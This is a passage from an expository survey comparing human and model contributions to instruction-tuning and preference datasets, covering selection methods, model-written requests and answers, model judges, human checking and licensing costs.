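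Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CROWDSELECT*, choose requests by how other models handle them. They used 100,000 machine-written requests with answers from 19 models, scored by reward models, and calculated three measures for each request:

- **difficulty**, the average score with its sign reversed;
- **separability**, the variance of the scores;
- **stability**, how closely the ranking by score follows the ranking by size within each family of models.

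Suppose four models score 2, 4, 8 and 10 on one request and 2, 2, 2 and 2 on another. The second request is harder, with an average score of 2 instead of 6, but its variance is 0, compared with 10 for the first. The second request may be unanswerable, or the reward model may be unable to judge the answers. A request that only the better models handle well, like the first, is more likely to be useful for training.

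The combined method adds up the three measures, with double weight on stability. It also sorts the requests into 10 clusters by meaning and takes the same number from each, so that one popular subject can't crowd out the rest. The training answer is the highest-scoring one. Li and colleagues tested the method on four models with 3 billion parameters, using a language model as judge:

| Model | Measure | No further tuning | Random examples | Selected examples |
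|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, pretrained | MT-Bench | 4.30 | 4.41 | 5.13 |
| | Arena-Hard | 50.0 | 75.3 | 80.6 |
| Llama 3.2, already tuned | MT-Bench | 6.20 | 6.36 | 7.10 |
| | Arena-Hard | 74.4 | 74.8 | 85.5 |
| Qwen 2.5, pretrained | MT-Bench | 6.04 | 6.50 | 6.63 |
| | Arena-Hard | 69.0 | 72.9 | 79.9 |
| Qwen 2.5, already tuned | MT-Bench | 7.14 | 6.79 | 7.13 |
| | Arena-Hard | 81.6 | 78.2 | 85.2 |

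Selected examples beat random ones every time, though for the pretrained Qwen model, selecting by separability alone scored higher on MT-Bench (7.08) than the full combination. Random examples made the already tuned Qwen model worse on both tests, and selected examples left its MT-Bench score where it began. A builder who compares a selection method only with random choice would miss this lack of improvement.

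The method could also rank requests that people wrote, since it needs only other models' answers to them. But getting 19 answers to every request takes a lot of computing, and the method in its present form would discard the human answers and keep the machine-written ones.

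## When can models write or label the data instead of people?

Models already write most of the answers in the newest open datasets. In the closest published comparison, models learned mathematics, code and common-sense reasoning better from other models' answers than from people's. However, requests from real users still seem to work better than requests that models invent. Models can also judge most pairs of answers, but their labels have improved reward models much more when the models doing the labelling had examples from people to follow.

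### Writing requests

*Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models* (Ma, Mizuki and colleagues, 2025) compared human-written requests with those in Magpie, a family of datasets written entirely by models. Magpie's builders give an instruction-tuned model only the part of the chat template that comes before a user's message, and the model continues by writing a request.

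For human requests, the team used LMSYS-Chat-1M, the public log of conversations with 25 models. They removed the conversations flagged as toxic, took the user's first message from each of the others and deleted duplicates, which left 453,889 requests. They threw away the old answers and had two open models, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Gemma-2-27B-IT, write new ones. They then trained four pretrained models and tested them on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations in which GPT-4 scores each answer from 1 to 10. This is how the set with Llama's answers did against the strongest Magpie set:

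| Model trained | Magpie | Human requests, Llama's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.40 | 6.82 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.47 | 6.79 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 5.61 | 7.10 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 6.85 | 6.49 |

The exception, OLMo, scored higher than its Magpie version on the first turn of each conversation (7.50 against 7.16) but much lower on the second (5.39 against 6.50). This Magpie set contains longer conversations, while Ma and colleagues trained on single exchanges.

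The two datasets in this table also differ in size and in which model wrote the answers. In two further comparisons, with Llama-3.1-8B as the model trained, the team held both constant:

| Answers written by | Pairs | Magpie requests | Human requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct | 49,052 | 5.61 | 6.20 |
| Gemma-2-27B-IT | 200,000 | 5.82 | 6.50 |

Ma and colleagues attribute these gaps entirely to the requests. However, they shrank their own datasets by keeping only the pairs whose answers a model had scored highest (the top 11% in the first row). Unless Magpie's builders selected as strictly, part of the gap comes from better answers.

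Answers made a bigger difference than requests. When the team trained the same Llama model on the log's original answers from 2023, it scored 4.15, even though they chose the best answer wherever a request had several. Replacing those answers with new ones therefore added about 2.7 points, while human requests added 0.6 or 0.7. The study includes no human-written answers, so it can't show whether people would have answered these requests better than the models did. It also doesn't test paid writers, since its requests came free from people who wanted something from a chatbot.

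The team also translated the requests into Japanese by machine and had the same two models answer them. All five models trained on the resulting data followed Japanese instructions better than when trained on an existing dataset written by GPT-4. But they didn't learn Japanese history or social manners from the training, and translated requests can't show what Japanese users would have asked.

Model-written requests can be more varied if the builder plans which topics they should cover. For *TaP*, Jin, Shen and colleagues (2025) took a list of 724 subjects from China's catalogue of undergraduate degrees and had GPT-4 invent types of question for each subject, then write the requests. Qwen2.5-7B scored 6.45 on AlignBench, a Chinese benchmark, after training on 19,840 of these requests with GPT-4's answers, compared with 4.88 after training on an existing Chinese dataset of 3.6 million examples.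 Like real users, the models that wrote the requests sometimes asked for a summary of an article without including it, or for real-world actions that no language model can perform, so the team had to add automatic checks for both mistakes.

### Writing answers

Ren, Wu and Liu (2024), in *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*, compared human and model answers to the same requests. They took five datasets in which people had written out full solutions or explanations, and had GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 answer the same questions. The training sets were small, with 1,000 questions for mathematics and common sense and fewer for code. These are the percentages of test questions that Mistral-7B-Instruct got right after training on each version:

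| Task | Human answers | GPT-4's answers | Claude's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 43.4 | 59.7 | 58.6 |
| Algebra (MATH) | 20.6 | 30.2 | 27.7 |
| Common sense (ECQA) | 68.0 | 72.2 | 71.4 |
| Code (HumanEval) | 32.3 | 36.6 | 37.2 |
| Code (MBPP) | 27.6 | 35.4 | 37.0 |

Llama-2-13B-chat gained less, but model answers still beat human ones in nine of its ten comparisons. Training on human answers could also make a model worse at tasks it could already do. Mistral solved 41.3% of the school mathematics problems before any of this training, 26.4% after training on human algebra solutions, and 55.3% after training on GPT-4's algebra solutions.

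One might expect the models' answers to be better for training because they explain more. The human algebra solutions averaged 162 tokens and GPT-4's 327. But when Ren and colleagues asked GPT-4 for longer, step-by-step solutions averaging 452 tokens, Mistral's score fell from 30.2% to 23.9%. They propose that a model learns better from answers that are "familiar" to it, which they measure by perplexity:

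perplexity = exp(SFT loss / n), for an answer of n tokens.

If a model gives every token of an answer a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2, and if it gives every token 0.25, the perplexity is 4. Before training, both models had much lower perplexity on the answers by GPT-4 and Claude than on the ones people wrote.

Perplexity is an imperfect measure of familiarity because it depends on the exact wording. *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a model may give a solution a high total probability but spread it over many phrasings. If ten phrasings are equally likely, none can have a probability above 0.1, so each looks less familiar than the solution is.

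The human answers in this comparison came from older benchmarks. They were not written to teach a chatbot and often showed only a line or two of working. For the common-sense questions, GPT-4 also received the correct choices and only had to explain them. The result is good evidence against hiring people to write out school mathematics, but it provides little evidence about letters, advice or languages that models write badly. For example, PLLuM's annotators could write a correct Polish email when GPT-4 could not.

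For open-ended conversation, the closest evidence measures which replies people prefer, not which replies make better training data. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), crowd workers compared a model's replies with those of human writers who had tried to produce nearly ideal conversations. They preferred the model's replies 56% of the time, and those of a second model, trained only to be helpful, 51% of the time. The researchers still expected their models to fall well short of a sophisticated human assistant. If they were right, the crowd workers' preferences didn't capture everything that made a human answer valuable.

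#### A good answer can be poor training material

Ichinose, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding* that a strong model's answers combine a way of responding to requests, which a smaller model needs to learn, with facts from the strong model's pretraining, which the smaller model can't easily absorb from a few examples. They see these facts as noise. Their argument fits the finding that models trained on ChatGPT's answers copied its style but not its accuracy.

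Their method, CoDIT, uses two versions of the model that writes the answers, one from before instruction tuning and one from after it. At each step it chooses the token v with the highest value of

log P_after(v) − log P_before(v).

Very rare tokens could win by accident, so the method considers only those to which the tuned version gives at least a fraction α of its top probability. Here is an invented example for the first word of the answer about the sourdough starter, with α set to 0.1:

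| Token | P_after | P_before | Difference in logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Probably | 0.30 | 0.05 | 1.79 |
| Moon | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 4.61, but excluded |

The cutoff is 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.05, so "Moon" is excluded and the answer begins with "Probably". The tuned version alone would most likely have begun with "No", but so would the untuned version, so that word reflects little of what tuning added.

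The team used three models to generate answers to 250,333 requests from LMSYS-Chat-1M, then trained three models of similar or smaller size on each set of answers. In all nine combinations, training on CoDIT's answers gave a higher WildBench score than training on the same model's ordinary answers, with an average of 48.9 against 45.3. Scores with CoDIT were also higher in eight of the nine combinations on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length, but in only five on MT-Bench.

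When a language model graded the training answers themselves, CoDIT's scored no higher than the ordinary ones. A builder who picks training answers by their apparent quality can therefore miss the ones that would improve the model most. Ichinose and colleagues conclude that CoDIT helps because it suppresses pretrained knowledge. Another possible explanation is that it exaggerates a chatbot's style, which the language models that judge all three benchmarks may score more highly.

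The result also seems to conflict with the idea that familiar answers are best. CoDIT deliberately avoids words that a pretrained model would have chosen anyway, and those words are probably familiar to the model being trained too. Familiarity may matter more for following a chain of reasoning, and contrast more for learning to behave as an assistant, but neither study tested this.

### Judging answers

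Jin and colleagues measured how often people and models agree on which answer is better. Three PhD students in computer science and six language models judged 300 pairs of Chinese answers:

| Who is compared | Lowest agreement | Highest agreement | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 76.7% | 80.0% | 78.4% |
| A person and a model | 74.3% | 90.3% | 82.9% |
| Two models | 89.6% | 96.0% | 92.7% |

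The models agreed with people slightly more often than people agreed with each other, and Jin and colleagues conclude that model labels reliably reflect human preferences. That conclusion is fair if the aim is to predict what these three people would choose, but the agreement doesn't show that the models are as accurate as people.

When people are evenly split on which answer is right, a model's rate of agreement with them doesn't show how accurate it is. Suppose 100 pairs each have a right answer. On 80 of them, each person is right 95% of the time, independently of the others, and so is the model. The other 20 contain a mistake that only half of people notice. Two people agree on 90.5% of the first group and 50% of the second, which is 82.4% overall. The model also agrees with a person 82.4% of the time, whether it misses the mistake in all 20 pairs or spots it in all 20, because half of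 people agree with it either way. Its accuracy is 76% if it always misses the mistake and 96% if it always spots it, compared with 86% for a person.

Jin's requests covered hundreds of fields, and three computer scientists would miss many mistakes in specialist subjects such as veterinary medicine. The high agreement between models is also a concern, because combining their votes adds little if they make the same mistakes.

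Wang and colleagues paid specialists to rate the answers in HelpSteer3-Preference, rather than use a model, for several reasons. GPT-4, which had labelled some earlier datasets, chose the better answer in only 86.0% of RewardBench's pairs, well behind the best reward models trained on human ratings. It also tends to prefer its own answers and those of models trained to sound like it. Wang and colleagues knew of no evidence on how well models acting as specialists compare with real specialists. They note that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring specialists as raters in 2025, even though these companies had the strongest models.

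Hiring by AI companies is only indirect evidence, and GPT-4's score is out of date. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) lists results on JudgeBench, a set of difficult response pairs in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. OpenAI's GPT-4o was right 59.8% of the time, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini was right 86.2% of the time at its highest effort setting. The case for specialists is therefore weaker where a model can work out the answer and check it than for questions that depend on professional experience or on what people want.

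### Dividing the labels between people and models

A builder doesn't have to choose one kind of rater for the whole dataset. Suppose people judge 85% of pairs correctly. A model is right on 95% of 8,000 easy pairs and 60% of 2,000 hard ones. The possible arrangements give these results:

| Who labels the 10,000 pairs | Correct labels |
|---|---|
| People label all of them | 8,500 |
| The model labels all of them | 8,800 |
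| People label a random 2,000, the model the rest | 8,740 |
| People label the 2,000 hard pairs, the model the rest | 9,300 |

The gain depends on identifying the hard pairs before anyone labels them. HyPER, a method developed with MultiPref's data, routes each pair to either a person or a model.

Skywork-Reward-V2 puts people to a different use. Liu and colleagues collected 40 million preference pairs from public datasets, many of which had unreliable labels, and spread a limited amount of human work across them. The first stage ran for eight rounds and produced about a million pairs:

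1. People check the labels of some pairs. They may use search engines and language models, but must make the final decision themselves.
2. The team trains a reward model on pairs that language models have labelled, and tests it on the pairs that people checked.
3. For each human-checked pair, a program searches the pool for similar ones. If the reward model got the pair wrong, the program may fetch up to eight. If the reward model was right and gave the correct choice a probability of p, the number is 8 × (1 − p), rounded up. A confident success (p = 0.9) brings in one new pair and a narrow one (p = 0.6) brings in four.
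4. Several language models label the new pairs. Their instructions include similar pairs with the labels that people gave, and the team combines the models' votes.

No people took part in the second stage. If the reward model's output matched a pair's existing label, the pair was left unchanged. Otherwise, language models judged it again in the same way. A second reward model, trained only on human-checked pairs, filtered the data further, leaving 26 million pairs. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on them averaged 85.8% on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8% for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

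More data alone doesn't explain the improvement. In an early version of the dataset, adding 12 million pairs with their original labels did not improve the reward model. In tests on the first round, filtering by language models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, which could be chance, while filtering by people raised it by 2.3. Showing the language models similar human-labelled pairs raised the score by 0.9 points compared with letting them label without examples.

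How the people worked mattered even more. The starting reward model scored 71.0, and the team trained it further on labels from three versions of the human task:

| What the raters had | Score |
|---|---|
| Only the conversation and the two answers | 71.4 |
| Also a model's notes on what a good answer needs | 72.1 |
| Also search engines, language models and a detailed procedure | 74.2 |

The same people labelled a different set of pairs for each version, and the sets alone could account for differences of up to 0.6 points, so the first gain of 0.4 may not be real. On this evidence, human labels were valuable mainly when people could check facts and run code. Letting raters use language models, which HelpSteer3-Preference forbade, probably catches more mistakes, but it makes the ratings less independent of the models that the dataset will train. A builder who allows this should make sure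 that raters don't just copy the model's verdict, as some crowd workers secretly do.

### People as checkers

If models write or label most of the data, people can concentrate on checking it. *COMPORCA* (Glass and Miron, 2026) shows how to find the examples that need checking. OpenOrca contains 4,233,923 examples of answers by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Glass and Miron wanted to find those that fail to give the user what they asked for. They had an open model, LongCat-2.0, judge each example five times, then labelled 450 examples by hand without seeing the model's votes.

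| Votes that the answer failed to deliver | Share of the dataset | Model and human label agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 94.75% | 97.3% |
| 1 to 4 of 5 | 3.97% | about 63% (by majority vote) |
| 5 of 5 | 1.28% | 86.7% |

Taking the majority of five votes from the model was no more accurate than asking it once (82.4% against 83.3% on the 450 examples). When only one or two of the five votes were for failure, the human label was failure more often than not. Repetition was useful because split votes identified doubtful cases, which a builder can delete or send to people.

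When the model makes the same mistake every time, its votes don't split. People checked 150 of the examples that all five votes had passed and found four failures. That is under 3%, but the group contains four million examples, so at that rate it could include about 107,000 failures, more than twice the number correctly identified in the five-vote group. Glass and Miron note that four cases are too few for a firm estimate, but a builder who checks only the doubtful cases would never find these failures.

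Using a different model doesn't necessarily help. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, given the same instructions, agreed with only 19.5% of a sample that LongCat-2.0 had unanimously marked as failures. Most of the disagreement concerned answers that say the supplied text doesn't contain the requested information. The human labels followed a written rule that counts such an answer as a failure unless the request offered "not enough information" as an option. Two people who applied the rule agreed on 96.7% of 150 examples, but one of them had written both the rule and the model's instructions. Their agreement shows that people can follow the rule, but it doesn't show that the rule suits every builder's purpose.

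Baiamonte, Zeinalipour and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-SFT*, had people check samples of a dataset in five European languages. Its 502,818 examples consist of translations and newly generated text, mostly by open models. For most of the component datasets, two reviewers with university training in the language graded 50 examples per language:

- **A**: correct and complete;
- **B**: generally correct, with minor problems;
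- **C**: major problems that make the example less useful for training;
- **D**: irrelevant or unusable.

Reviewers didn't know whether an example was translated or generated, or which model had produced it. They often used B for borderline cases, which made the line between A and B unstable, so the team merged the two grades before measuring agreement. They reported agreement of at least 0.87 for every dataset and language.

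Merging is reasonable if the decision is whether to keep an example, but it also makes agreement easier. The choice of measure also has a large effect on the agreement score. Baiamonte and colleagues used Gwet's AC2 because kappa can be very low when nearly every example gets the same grade. If two reviewers both accept 46 of 50 examples, and each rejects two that the other accepts, they agree 92% of the time. Chance agreement under kappa is 92.3%, so kappa is −0.04. With two options, chance agreement under Gwet's measure is 2π(1 − π), where π is the share accepted. This gives 2 × 0.96 × 0.04 = 7.7%, so Gwet's measure is 0.91, even though the reviewers never agreed that an example was bad. A high value in a mostly good dataset shows that reviewers accept the same examples, but not that they can recognise the bad ones.

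Reviewers accepted more than 90% of the examples they checked in most of the datasets, but only 72% in a set of Italian requests with strict formal constraints, such as using certain keywords. If the examples they checked are typical, roughly 4,000 of the 15,000 in the Italian set have serious problems. Some answers broke the constraints, and some requests couldn't be answered, such as one that asked how many awards "the actress" had won without naming her. People reviewed every example in the safety datasets, which were much smaller.

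### Licences and costs

OpenAI bans the use of its models' output to build competitors. The ban led Databricks to write Dolly, and it still restricts what builders can use. Baiamonte and colleagues considered 59 existing datasets and rejected 45, most of them because a proprietary model with restrictive terms had written some of the content. Others had unsuitable licences or too little documentation to tell. A dataset with a permissive licence can still contain restricted content. OpenOrca has the MIT licence, but its answers come from OpenAI's models. Such terms also restrict the use of models' ratings, which Wang and colleagues give as another reason not to use GPT-4 as a rater.

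Builders have found several ways around these terms. Ma and colleagues replaced the chat log's answers with answers from open models. Baiamonte and colleagues kept some datasets and regenerated only the parts that came from restricted models. For HelpSteer3-Preference, NVIDIA replaced ChatGPT's earlier turns in the conversations. It also signed a contract with the French company Mistral that let it publish answers from two Mistral models.

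If a person needed a minute for each example, labelling all of OpenOrca once would take about 70,000 hours. Labelling only the 168,157 examples with split votes would take about 2,800 hours. LongCat-2.0 made 21 million judgements for the project, using 15 billion tokens of input and output. Generating answers can take even less computing. For example, Ma and colleagues produced more than 450,000 answers with Gemma-2-27B-IT on a single graphics processor.

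Machine judgements become expensive when a builder wants many comparisons from a top model. Jin and colleagues collected answers from 65 models to each request, enough to form 2,080 pairs per request. They grouped similar answers and kept five, leaving ten pairs, and then had every judge compare each pair twice, once in each order. Even so, GPT-4 cost so much that they used it only for the 27,715 requests it had written and used open models for the other 50,929.
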